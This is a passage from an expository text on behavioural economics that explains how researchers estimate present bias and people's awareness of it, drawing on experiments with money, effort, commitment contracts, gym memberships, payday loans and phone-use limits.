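Many earlier experiments used money instead of food or work. But β concerns when people feel a benefit or cost, and money brings little enjoyment until they spend it. Suppose someone with a β of 0.6 can have $20 today or $22 in three weeks. If they have savings, they can take the $22, spend $20 from their savings today and end up $2 ahead. Their choice then shows only that their savings earn less than 10 percent in three weeks. Someone without present bias might take the $20 because their account is empty and the rent is due.

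The design of an experiment can also make people look present-biased. Participants who doubt that a later payment will arrive, or who would have to come back to collect it, have a good reason to take the money today. So do people who find it hard to work out what the delayed payment is worth. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment in which James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger offered people a choice between a guaranteed payment soon and a later payment with an 80 percent chance of arriving. People tended to prefer the earlier payment. When the earlier payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving and the later one had a 40 percent chance, people appeared more patient, although the later payment was still 80 percent as likely as the earlier one. Certainty seems to have attracted them to the earlier payment in the first case, and in most experiments only immediate payment is certain.

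Andreoni and Sprenger also developed a method that deals with several of these problems. Participants divide a sum of money between two dates at various interest rates, and both payments arrive in the same way. Andreoni and Sprenger found no present bias among students. Augenblick and colleagues used the method with their own participants, who divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart and received cash in the laboratory. The estimate of β was 0.974 using all the choices and 0.988 using only the three-week delays. Both were significantly closer to 1 than the estimate for work.

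Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How Soon Is Now?*, suspected that some experimenters had accidentally eliminated present bias from their experiments. Andreoni and Sprenger had delivered both early and late payments by check to make them equally convenient, so money for "today" arrived in a campus mailbox by the end of the business day. In other studies it took a day or more. If people think of even a short wait as "later", no payment in these experiments was immediate, and β could not have affected the choices.

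Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with 494 people in Nairobi, using Kenya's mobile money system, M-Pesa. Participants could turn the money into cash at a shop across the street. Each participant divided money between two dates 48 times. In one version, payments due that day reached people's phones as they left the session, and the estimates of β ranged from 0.902 to 0.924. In the other version, the same-day payments arrived at the end of the business day, and people discounted later payments by less than 1 percent relative to the same-day ones.

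In Nairobi, most people with substantial savings sometimes took part of the money early, even at interest rates above 100 percent over four weeks, contrary to what the savings argument predicts. In Berkeley, by contrast, people put all the money on one date in 86 percent of their choices, as they would if they were simply seeking the best return.

Behavior in the two experiments was more similar than the estimates of β suggest. In Berkeley, people allocated about 50 cents more of their $20, or roughly 2.5 percent, to the earlier date when that date was today. In Nairobi, the shift was 2.8 percent. The estimates probably differ because people who split their money between dates must get less out of each additional dollar on a given date, and in a model that allows for this, only a stronger bias produces the same shift.

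Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method of dividing a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but less so when the reward was money. The type of reward was the main source of differences between studies. Selective reporting modestly exaggerated present bias, and the type of reward mattered less after correcting for it. In the studies that used money, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the "immediate" payment, which supports the result from Nairobi.

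### Whether one person has one β

Economic models usually give each person a single β for all kinds of choices. Augenblick and colleagues checked this assumption with the 75 people who made choices about both work and money. They classified anyone with an estimated β below 0.99 as present-biased. By that measure, 56 percent were present-biased about work and 33 percent about money. Across people, the two estimates were essentially uncorrelated (−0.05). When the data from weeks 4 to 6 were included, the estimates remained uncorrelated, but being classified as present-biased about work had a correlation of 0.24 with being classified as present-biased about money.

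People may still have a single β for all goods. Nearly 60 percent of participants had an estimate close to 1 for money, but people with savings would have such an estimate whatever their true β. A fairer test would compare two things that people experience immediately, such as food and effort. Even so, an observer who measured someone's β from payments could not safely use it to interpret how that person puts off work.

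Estimates for a single good are not very stable either. Sadoff and colleagues measured the same people's tendency to switch to less healthy food on two occasions, and the correlation between the two measurements was between 0.2 and 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky square these numbers and conclude that lasting differences between people explain only 4 to 11 percent of the variation in switching. Those shares may be too low. If each measurement is the sum of a stable trait and unrelated noise, the trait's share of the variation is the correlation itself, or 20 to 33 percent. Either way, most of the variation comes from things that change between occasions. For the work experiment, Strack and Taubinsky attribute at most 2 percent of the variation to lasting differences.

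Low stability shows only that lasting differences between people are a small part of what the experiments measure, so everyone might still have about the same β. But if the results depend so much on the occasion, taste shocks could be large enough to affect the average result as well.

### How an unbiased person can break most of their plans

Strack and Taubinsky show that surprises need not balance out, though revision studies usually rely on the idea that they do. Suppose someone with no present bias is choosing between a healthy and an unhealthy snack. On 80 percent of days they will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20 percent they will feel overfull and prefer the healthy snack by 5 units. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be, so they choose the healthy snack, which is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. When the day comes,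 they will switch to the unhealthy snack with 80 percent probability.

Both choices are the best this person could make with what they knew at the time. Counting switches gives every day equal weight, but someone making a plan gives more weight to the days when the choice matters most.

The same preferences can reproduce the main result of the snack experiment. Suppose 62 percent of people know a week ahead how they will feel, and 38 percent don't know. Everyone who doesn't know chooses the healthy snack in advance, and so do a fifth of those who know, which makes about 50 percent. On the day, 20 percent choose the healthy snack, so about 30 percent of people have switched to the unhealthy snack, and nobody has switched the other way.

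Richer choices don't solve the problem. Suppose someone is dividing 42 chocolates between two weeks. In advance, they choose 21 for each week. When the first week arrives, they eat 30 half of the time and 14 the other half, for an average of 22. The observer knows that the utility of eating x chocolates is log x multiplied by a weight, θ₁ in the first week and θ₂ in the second, which varies with the person's appetite and averages 1. When the first week arrives, the person maximizes

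θ₁ log x + βθ₂ log(42 − x)

and therefore chooses x so that x/(42 − x) = θ₁/(βθ₂). This ratio is 2.5 when they eat 30 chocolates and 0.5 when they eat 14.

Suppose that between planning and eating, the person learns only about their first-week appetite. Then θ₂ is still 1 as far as they know, and θ₁ must be either 2.5β or 0.5β. These average 1.5β, and since the average has to be 1, β must be 2/3. If they learn only about their second-week appetite, the same reasoning gives a β of 1.2, which would mean they give extra weight to the future. If they learn about both, they may have no bias.

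| What the person learns about | First week's weight (θ₁) when they eat 30 or 14 | Second week's weight (θ₂) when they eat 30 or 14 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week only | 1.67 or 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both weeks | 1.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 1 |
| Second week only | 1 | 0.33 or 1.67 | 1.2 |

Strack and Taubinsky built a similar example that roughly matches the Berkeley work data. A person plans to do half of the work on the earlier date and on average does 45 percent. Economists usually assume, in effect, that the person learns how hard the work will be on both dates, and that the two difficulties are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption, β is 0.82 if the disutility of work rises with the square of the amount done. If the person learns only about the earlier date, β is 0.72, and if they learn only about the later date, it is 0.93. If disutility rises with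 the cube instead, the three estimates are 0.67, 0.41 and 1.11, in the same order. An observer who sees only the two sets of choices cannot tell which assumption is right.

Augenblick and colleagues had considered one form of uncertainty, surprises in how quickly work becomes more unpleasant. They assumed that these affected both dates equally and found that such surprises would make people look less biased than they are. Strack and Taubinsky's examples show that surprises affecting the two dates differently can distort the estimate in either direction.

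### What would refute time consistency

Strack and Taubinsky call a person time-consistent if the person ranks options in advance by the average utility each will later provide, weighting each possible mood by its true probability. They asked what evidence could rule out time consistency if an observer knew exactly how often the person would later rank the options in each possible way.

With two snacks, an observer can rule out changing moods as the explanation only if the person prefers one in advance and the other on the day every time. If the person would still want the planned snack in even one mood, a strong enough preference in that mood could explain the plan, because observers see which snack people prefer but not by how much.

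The theorem extends this to choices along a scale, such as how much work to do now, provided that each person has a best amount on the day and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Suppose a worker plans to do half of the tasks in the first week. Their choices would refute time consistency if they did less than half every time the first week came around, as present bias would make them do, or more than half every time. If they ever did exactly half, or did less on some occasions and more on others, an unbiased person could have made the same choices.

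When the observer knows only some of the person's rankings, a contradiction can also involve more than two options. Suppose someone prefers D to B and A to C in advance, but on the day always prefers B to A and C to D. No pair of options is reversed, but the rankings form a circle, with C above D, D above B, B above A and A above C. No set of average utilities can produce such a circle. When options have no natural order, as with different foods, the observer must also check for contradictions between lotteries over them.

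In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky note that researchers rarely observe such stark reversals. The test works well if nothing relevant can change between the two choices. But the more people's wishes vary from day to day, the less likely the test is to detect even a strong bias.

The theorem allows for some people with implausible preferences. Someone who wants the planned snack on 20 percent of days must want it more than four times as strongly on those days as they want the other snack on the rest. That seems possible for a person who feels overfull. At 1 percent of days, the preference would have to be more than 99 times as strong. An observer who could justify a limit on the strength of preferences could reject time consistency more often, and Strack and Taubinsky prove a version of their result for observers with this kind of information.

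Strack and Taubinsky still see some value in the revision studies. In most of them, people switch toward the more immediately gratifying option, and Strack and Taubinsky consider it unlikely that coincidence or unpublished results can explain this. Explaining all of these studies without present bias would require the right kind of surprise in each one. The evidence therefore favors the existence of present bias, but it is much weaker on the size of β in any one study.

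### Comparing prices instead of choices

Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring how strongly people prefer an option by asking what they would pay for it, both in advance and on the day. Suppose the experimenter asks the snack eater both times, and any money changes hands at the same later date. In advance, the person would pay $1 to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80 percent of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20 percent of the time, which averages to 20 cents in favor of the healthy snack. An unbiased person with the same prices on the day would have paid 20 cents in advance, not $1. The unhealthy snack has therefore become more attractive as it has come closer, even though this person switches exactly as often as the unbiased person did.

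For work, an observer can calculate β directly from the prices people ask. Let c be the unpleasantness of a job in dollars, and suppose the pay, w, comes later. In advance, β multiplies both the unpleasantness and the pay, so the person accepts the job if w is at least c. On the day, β multiplies only the pay, so w must be at least c/β. If the unpleasantness is equally likely to be $6 or $14, someone with a β of 0.8 will ask for $10 in advance and either $7.50 or $17.50 on the day. Dividing the $10 by the average price on the day, $12.50, gives 0.8. The taste shocks average out because the observer is now averaging the strength of preferences. Augenblick and Rabin used this approach in a 2019 experiment on paid work.

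The method requires an extra dollar to be worth the same whatever happens between the two dates. This is reasonable when the sums are small and the shock affects something unrelated, such as appetite. Strack and Taubinsky suggest that work or consumption a year away could be used instead of money, since people are unlikely to learn much within a week about how they will feel about it then. Large payments in the near future are less suitable, because someone may lose income or face an unexpected bill in the meantime.

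A mistaken forecast can also create a gap between the two prices. An unbiased worker who expects $8 to make up for a job's unpleasantness, when it really takes $10 on average, will ask for $8 when setting a price in advance and $10 when setting it on the day. A worker with a β of 0.8 who forecasts correctly could give the same answers.

If the value of money does change, the method can make an unbiased person appear biased. For example, suppose an unbiased worker has a job whose unpleasantness is always 10. In advance, they expect a dollar to be worth 1 unit of utility on average, so they ask for $10. By the day of the work, they have learned whether a dollar will be worth 0.5 or 1.5 units, which are equally likely, so they ask for either $20 or about $6.67. The average is $13.33, so the observer calculates a β of 0.75.

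The error can also hide a real bias. Suppose the job's unpleasantness is 2 when a dollar is worth 0.5 and 18 when it is worth 1.5. A worker with a β of 0.8 will ask for $10 in advance and either $5 or $15 on the day. The amounts they ask for on the day also average $10, so they will look unbiased.

Strack and Taubinsky proved that when taste shocks can affect both the good and the yardstick, the observer can conclude only that β lies between the lowest and highest values calculated from single occasions. For the unbiased worker, those values are 10/20 and 10/6.67, so β could be anything between 0.5 and 1.5. They applied the result to the Berkeley experiment, where the yardstick for work in one week was work in the next, and a busy week could affect either. Even after they dropped the most extreme 20 percent of the individual estimates, any β from 0.66 to 1.12 was consistent with the data.

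## What people will pay to change their own future behavior

Extra options can't hurt people who expect to choose well later, because such people can ignore the options they don't want. Someone who pays to remove an option, or to make it more expensive, presumably expects to choose it later and would rather not. This looks like direct evidence of a conflict between present and future selves, and it doesn't require comparing choices made on two different days.

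Ericson and Laibson define a taste for commitment as a strict preference for restricting one's own future options. A smoker who flushes cigarettes down the toilet shows this preference. The definition excludes a general who burns a bridge to show the enemy that the army can't retreat, because the purpose is to influence someone else. Laibson's example of commitment is a researcher who promises to pay three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft isn't finished by Friday night.

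### Who would accept a penalty

In the earlier example, an exercise session costs 6 and brings a later benefit of 8, with each unit worth one dollar. Now the gym offers a contract that charges the person $3 later if they stay home. On the day, someone with a β of 0.6 compares 0.6 × (8 + 3) = 6.6 with the cost of 6, and goes. If they are sophisticated, they know that without the contract they would stay home and miss a session that they value at 2 when they plan ahead. They would therefore pay up to $2 for the contract, due at the same later date, even though it can only take money from them.

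An unbiased person would go anyway, so they have no use for the contract, and they will refuse it if there is any uncertainty. If a twisted ankle sometimes raises the effort of exercising to 14, nobody should exercise on those days, but they would still owe $3 under the contract. The table shows what each of three people expects the contract to be worth to them.

| Person | Bad ankle one day in four | Bad ankle every other day |
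|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, β = 0.6 | +$0.75 | −$0.50 |
| Naive, β = 0.6 | −$0.75 | −$1.50 |
| Unbiased | −$0.75 | −$1.50 |

The naive person and the unbiased one both refuse because they expect to go whenever their ankle is fine. The sophisticated person accepts only if bad days are rare enough. In this example, acceptance would identify a person who has a bias and knows it, but we could infer almost nothing from a refusal.

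### Savings, smoking and data entry

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to design a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, picked at random. Of these, 202 (28.4 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group.

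Ashraf and colleagues had also asked hypothetical questions about waiting for money. Women who were less patient when a trade-off involved the present than when it was entirely in the future were more likely to open the account, as we would expect if they had a present bias and knew it.

Some clients may have had another reason to want the account, since locking savings in a woman's own name may protect them from her husband as well as from her future self. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account.

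In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which they deposited their own money for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got it back, and the rest lost it to charity. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* lists the experiment among cases where people may be trying to constrain their own choices. Only 11 percent of the smokers accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

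In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan studied full-time data-entry workers in India for about a year. The workers normally earned a fixed rate for each piece of accurate work. On some days, they could choose a target and would earn only half the usual rate if they missed it. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so choosing one could never raise their pay for the same output.

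Workers still set themselves a target about a third of the time, and having the choice raised output by about 2 percent. They also worked harder as payday approached, although their pay rate was the same every day. Kaur and colleagues assigned paydays at random, so busy days of the week could not explain this. Workers whose effort rose most before payday also chose the penalty contracts more often and gained the most from them, and this relationship became stronger with experience. Two separate signs of present bias therefore appeared in the same people, which is more convincing evidence than a take-up rate alone.

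### Why so few people commit

These experiments show that some people will restrict themselves when a researcher offers them the chance. Laibson (2015), in *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?*, points out that markets offer very little such commitment unless behavioral economists or their students are involved. The best-known company, stickK, was founded by two economists and a student they recruited. Even in experiments, usually only a minority accept, and few will pay much. In the Berkeley work experiment, commitment was popular when it was free but not when participants had to pay for it. Laibson mentions an exception, Frank Schilbach's study of alcohol and self-control in India.

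Low demand for commitment could mean that few people have a present bias, or that most are unaware of it. Laibson shows that commitment can be unattractive even to people who have a substantial bias and know it.

In the model, a person has to do a task that takes an hour, such as joining an employer's retirement plan. Each day of delay costs $5, which adds up to $1,825 over a year. The value of an hour of the person's time varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. They learn each day's value only that morning. The person has a β of 0.7 and is sophisticated. Beforehand, they can commit to doing the task on the first day, whatever their time turns out to be worth.

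Committing costs $20 on average. Without a commitment, the person in the model does the task on the first day when an hour is worth less than about $14.70. Their expected total cost, including the daily losses, is about $16, so they prefer not to commit. An unbiased person would do the task on the first day when an hour was worth less than $20, at an expected total cost of $15. Present bias therefore costs this person only about $1, while a commitment that ignores how busy they are would cost them about $4 more than not committing.

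Commitment could become worthwhile if each day of delay cost more, between about $11 and $37. Below that range, the freedom to wait for a convenient day is worth more than commitment. Above it, the person would do the task immediately without commitment. Even within the range, committing never saves them more than about $2, so nobody would sign a contract that takes $5 worth of time and money to set up.

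Partial naivety narrows the range further. A person with a β of 0.7 who expects it to be 0.85 will want to commit only if the daily loss is between about $15 and $27, and even then they expect committing to save them less than 50 cents. If the value of their time hardly varied, they would value a deadline more, but they would still refuse any contract that cost $3.53 or more.

The savings are small partly because a moderate departure from a good plan usually does little harm. In the earlier effort example, the person with a β of 0.6 puts in 40 percent less effort than planned. Judged in advance, the effort they do put in is worth 0.6 − 0.6²/2 = 0.42, only 16 percent less than the 0.5 they would get from the full plan.

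Laibson argues that in settings like this one, people want commitment only under special conditions, though some reasonable parameter values do produce that demand. The result depends on the task and the kind of deadline available, but it means that an observer cannot use low demand for commitment as evidence that present bias is rare.

### When the penalty is too weak

Some people who accept a contract misjudge how strong it needs to be. In the exercise example, suppose a person has a β of 0.6 but expects it to be 0.7. They expect to stay home without a penalty, because 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 is less than 6, so they choose a penalty of $1, which they think is enough because 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 is more than 6. On the day, they compare 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 with 6, stay home and lose the dollar. A fully naive person would also have stayed home but kept the dollar, because they would have expected to exercise without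 a contract and so not accepted one.

John, in *When Commitment Fails*, found what may be the same mistake in a field experiment with low-income clients who were randomly offered an installment savings account. They chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average bank savings increased considerably, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to overcome their self-control problems. So an observer who uses the chosen penalty to measure how much help a person needs may underestimate their bias.

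### People who commit in both directions

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the people who accept commitment contracts are the ones who have a present bias and know it. In an experiment on gym attendance, 1,248 people could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they went to the gym on at least a set number of days, such as 12, over the next four weeks. Compared with the first option, the second could only lose them money, so it worked like a penalty for missing the target. Many people chose it, and the contracts significantly increased exercise.

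The experiment also included contracts for going less. Participants could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they stayed below a certain number of visits. In the β-δ model, nobody wants this contract if exercise is unpleasant now and beneficial later. A few people might feel that they exercise too much, but those people should refuse the contracts for going more. Yet about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

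Carrera and colleagues attribute much of this to noisy valuation, meaning that people struggle to work out what such a contract is worth to them. Errors in a yes-or-no choice don't cancel out when most people should say no. Suppose a contract is worth −$5 to everyone, but each person misjudges its value by up to $10 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A quarter of them will accept a contract that makes them worse off. Participants may also accept because they think the researchers want them to, or because signing sounds responsible.

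Two further results make it hard to infer how well people know their own bias from whether they accept a commitment contract. People who accepted contracts were not noticeably more biased, or more aware of a bias, by the study's other measures. And when the researchers gave some participants information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, though on the simplest account of commitment it should have risen. It may have fallen because partially naive people can want a contract when they overestimate how well it will work. The person in the $1 penalty example would refuse the contract if they learned that their β was 0.6.

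Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts made participants worse off on average. Paying people for each visit would have been a more efficient way to raise attendance by the same amount, because it does not penalize them for staying home when they have a good reason.

### A better question to ask

The same experiment also measured perceived present bias with a reward instead of a penalty. The researchers asked people how much they would pay for an incentive that rewarded each visit, and how often they expected to go if they had it.

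Let b be the benefit of a visit and p the payment for it, both received later. The cost of going varies from day to day, and a person goes when it is below β(b + p). But the value they place on the incentive in advance depends on their expectation that they will go when the cost is below β̂(b + p).

A small rise in p affects them in two ways. It brings extra money on the visits they would have made anyway, and it leads to some additional visits. On those additional visits, the cost is right at the limit, β̂(b + p). An unbiased person's limit is b + p, so an additional visit costs them exactly as much as it brings, and they value the rise only for the money. For someone who expects to be biased, each additional visit brings b + p at a cost of β̂(b + p). In advance, they value it at the difference, (1 − β̂)(b + p). So

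value of a small rise in p = (expected attendance × rise in p) + (1 − β̂)(b + p) × (expected rise in attendance)

The last term is the excess value of the incentive, the amount a person would pay for its effect on their own behavior. For a larger rise, the formula is approximately correct if the observer uses average attendance and average payment over the rise.

The table compares a sophisticated person with an unbiased person whose costs vary more. Both value a visit at 8, and all costs within each range are equally likely.

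| | Sophisticated, β = 0.6 | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of going | $0 to $10 | $0 to $16.67 |
| Attendance with no incentive | 48% | 48% |
| Attendance with $1 per visit | 54% | 54% |
| Value of the incentive, per day | $0.71 | $0.51 |

An observer could not tell these people apart by their attendance alone, even after introducing the incentive, but could do so by how much they value the incentive. Attendance averages 51 percent over the rise, so the incentive is worth 51 cents a day to the unbiased person. It will pay 54 cents a day on average, but the unbiased person subtracts the effort of the additional visits. The sophisticated person would pay 20 cents more than the unbiased person, which matches the formula (0.4 × 8.5 × 0.06 = 0.204).

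Dividing the excess by the rise in attendance gives $3.40 for each additional visit. A smaller bias and a larger benefit could give the same amount, but a second incentive can separate β̂ from b. If the payment rises from $4 to $5, the excess is $5.00 per additional visit. The average payment is $4 higher than before and the excess is $1.60 higher, so 1 − β̂ is 1.60/4, or 0.4, and the benefit b is $8.

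Random errors are less of a problem for valuations than for yes-or-no choices. If people are as likely to overvalue an incentive as to undervalue it, the errors cancel out in the average. In the yes-or-no example above, they produced a take-up rate of 25 percent. Averaging does not remove a shared tendency to exaggerate, such as when people want to seem keen on exercise. The method also assumes that people care about the expected amount of money but not the risk, and that money is worth the same to them in every situation the incentive covers.

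The measure identifies β̂, not β, because a fully naive person puts no excess value on an incentive and so looks unbiased. To estimate β, Carrera and colleagues also had to compare expected attendance with actual attendance. They estimated β̂ at about 0.84 and β at about 0.55, so participants foresaw only about a third of their bias. Researchers have made similar comparisons for gym memberships, payday loans and phone use.

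### Learning from offers of limits

Suppose an AI system offers people a way to limit themselves, such as a lock on a video app after 11 p.m. If a user refuses, the system should hardly change its estimate of what they want, because they may be happy with how much they watch, may wrongly expect to stop on their own, or may want to be free to watch late on some nights. A system that takes refusal as proof that the user values late viewing will be wrong most often about naive users, who are the least likely to ask for help.

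Acceptance is better evidence but still weak, especially if the lock is free and easy to switch off. A user might accept because the app suggested it or because they share the device with a child. To estimate how many people accept almost any offer, the system could offer some users a limit that makes little sense for them, as Carrera and colleagues did with contracts for going to the gym less. If nearly as many users accept that limit as accept the lock, little can be inferred from either acceptance rate.

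The system could learn more by offering small rewards for stopping at eleven, asking what users would pay for them, and recording how often users expected to stop and how often they did. Few products collect such data, and the answers would need to have real consequences for users. A user who accepts a lock and then keeps overriding it also gives the system some information, but it is ambiguous because the user may have underestimated their bias or may have had good reasons to stay up that they did not foresee.

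## People's forecasts of their own behavior

Researchers can compare people's plans with their choices to measure β, but not β̂, the bias that people expect of themselves. To learn about β̂, they also ask people to predict their own behavior.

### Why two of the three answers are not enough

Suppose a worker earns $1 per task, paid a month later, and doing e tasks is as unpleasant as losing e²/20 dollars. In advance, the worker wants to do 10 tasks, the number that maximizes e − e²/20. On the day, they multiply the pay by β but not the unpleasantness of the work, so they do 10β tasks. They predict they will do 10β̂ tasks, because they expect their β to be β̂.

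With a β of 0.6 and a β̂ of 0.8, the worker wants to do 10 tasks, predicts that they will do 8, and does 6. An observer who knows all three task counts can calculate β as 6/10 and β̂ as 8/10. The table compares this worker with four others, some of whom find the work more unpleasant and so want to do less of it.

| Worker | Wants in advance | Predicts | Does | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially naive | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
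| Naive | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sophisticated | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Naive, milder bias | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Unbiased | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

An observer who doesn't ask for predictions cannot tell the three workers with a β of 0.6 apart. One who records only predictions and behavior will confuse the partially naive worker with the one who has a milder bias and is unaware of it, since both predict 8 and do 6. This observer will also confuse the sophisticated worker with the unbiased one, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that a person is unbiased. An observer who knows only what people want and what they predict can identify β̂, but β could have any value.

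Simple division works here only because the unpleasantness rises with the square of the number of tasks. Researchers can avoid this assumption by offering several wages. No matter how the unpleasantness rises, the partially naive worker does as many tasks on the day for $1 each as they would have chosen in advance for 60 cents each. They predict that they will do as many for $1 each as they would choose in advance for 80 cents each.

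### Gym contracts

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, inferred people's expectations from the contracts they signed, using three years of attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month, at over $17 per visit. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. They each paid the club about $1,400 over their membership, about $600 more than they would have paid using passes.

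The contract would have been a good choice if members had gone as often as they expected. They predicted 9.5 visits a month, which would have cost $7 to $9 each at the clubs' fees of $70 to $85, but actual attendance was 4.17 visits a month.

A sophisticated person might also overpay, choosing a flat fee so that each gym visit is free on the day. But a sophisticated person would not predict more than twice as many visits as they make, as these members did, and should not be slow to cancel. On average, members let more than two full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract. Members with a monthly contract paid extra for the freedom to leave, yet they were 17 percent more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a full year. The monthly contract renewed automatically and the annual one did not, so people who put off paperwork would stay in the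 first and let the second lapse.

The forecasts and attendance records give only two of the three quantities, and other mistakes could explain the gap between them. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, but people may be overconfident about their future self-control or about how efficiently they will get through unpleasant activities. Forgetting could explain the late cancellations, and pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings apart from the forecasts.

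DellaVigna and Malmendier note that if an observer assumed gym members knew how often they would go, the observer would wrongly conclude from their contracts that monthly members went at least twice a week.

New gym members also seem to overestimate how often they will go. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a trial in which 836 new members predicted they would go three times a week on average. They went twice in the first week and were down to once a week after eight weeks.

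### Unpleasant work at different wages

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured all three quantities in the same people. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, on the same day and on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for any future date, for an estimated β of 0.83.

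Participants foresaw very little of this. Augenblick and Rabin report individual estimates that imply participants understood 9 to 18 percent of their present bias. If β is 0.83, β̂ would be about 0.97 or 0.98. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of 1.00 to 1.01 for the group as a whole. Augenblick and Rabin had reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice, which may have encouraged them to do what they had predicted. If so, they would have fallen even further short of their predictions without the reminder.

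People may understand present bias in general without expecting it of themselves. Cerrone and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Fedyk, in which estimates of participants' β ranged from 0.82 to 0.86. Participants' predictions about other people implied a β of 0.87, close to those estimates. Their predictions about themselves implied a β̂ of 1.03 to 1.05, meaning that they expected to show no present bias.

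### Payday loans

Payday borrowers predict their own behavior much better. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically costing $15 per $100 for two weeks. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, surveyed 1,205 borrowers at 41 stores in Indiana and used a state database to see who borrowed again. On average, borrowers thought they had a 70 percent chance of taking out another loan within eight weeks, and 74 percent of the control group did. They also surveyed 103 experts, who on average expected borrowers to put their chance at only 40 percent.

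Unbiased people who often run short of money would predict their borrowing accurately too, so the researchers also had to find out what borrowers wanted. They described a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks and asked how large a guaranteed payment would be just as good. Borrowers said the reward would lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. Their chance of earning it would therefore be 30 percent without extra effort to avoid borrowing and 50 percent with it. An unbiased borrower who didn't mind risk would value the reward at about $40, midway between $30 and $50. Borrowers valued it at $52.

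The extra $12 is the excess value that the gym experiment in the previous section used to estimate β̂, and a rough version of the calculation works here too:

- **Perceived bias.** An excess of $12 for a 20-point fall in borrowing is $60 for each loan avoided. The average loan was $373, so a borrower owed about $427 including the fee. Adding half of the $100 reward makes the average amount at stake $477. Dividing 60 by 477 gives 0.13, so β̂ is about 0.87.
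- **Actual bias.** Borrowers expected $100 to change their chance of borrowing by 20 points, or one point for every $5. They would therefore have predicted the true 74 percent if borrowing again had cost them $20 less. This makes β smaller than β̂ in the ratio of 407 to 427, so β is about 0.83.

These figures match the top of the researchers' ranges, 0.76 to 0.87 for β̂ and 0.74 to 0.83 for β. The lower values allow for borrowers' dislike of risk, which the researchers measured by asking what a coin flip for $100 was worth to them. The average answer was $42. Borrowers therefore had a substantial bias and knew about most of it.

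They were much worse at predicting the reward's effect. They expected it to lower borrowing by 20 points, but it lowered borrowing by about 4. Some borrowers may have forgotten about it, since recipients claimed only 44 percent of the $100 gift cards, compared with 76 percent of the $10 cards they got for taking the survey.

The estimates depend only on what borrowers expected when they valued the reward, so a mistaken belief about it does not invalidate them. They would be wrong, however, if borrowers exaggerated their answers to please the researchers. If borrowers said 20 points but really expected 10, the same rough calculation would give a β̂ of 0.64 and a β of 0.58.

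### Phone use

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an app to record the phone use of about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They focused on web browsers and five tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube. The average participant used these browsers and apps for a total of 153 minutes a day.

The researchers offered a random group a bonus for cutting back over three weeks, equivalent to $2.50 for each hour saved. The group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the bonus ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

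Another random group could set daily time limits for themselves, which in most cases they could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks of the twelve-week study. Access to the limits lowered use by 22 minutes a day on average. When participants without limits or a bonus predicted their use for the next three weeks, they underestimated it by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent.

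The 4 percent error has to be compared with the size of the self-control problem. In the first three weeks, the limits lowered use by 24.3 minutes a day, which Allcott and colleagues took as the difference between people's actual use and the use they wanted in advance. Participants who did not foresee the problem at all would have underestimated their use by 24.3 minutes. The actual participants underestimated it by a quarter of that, so they foresaw about three quarters of the problem.

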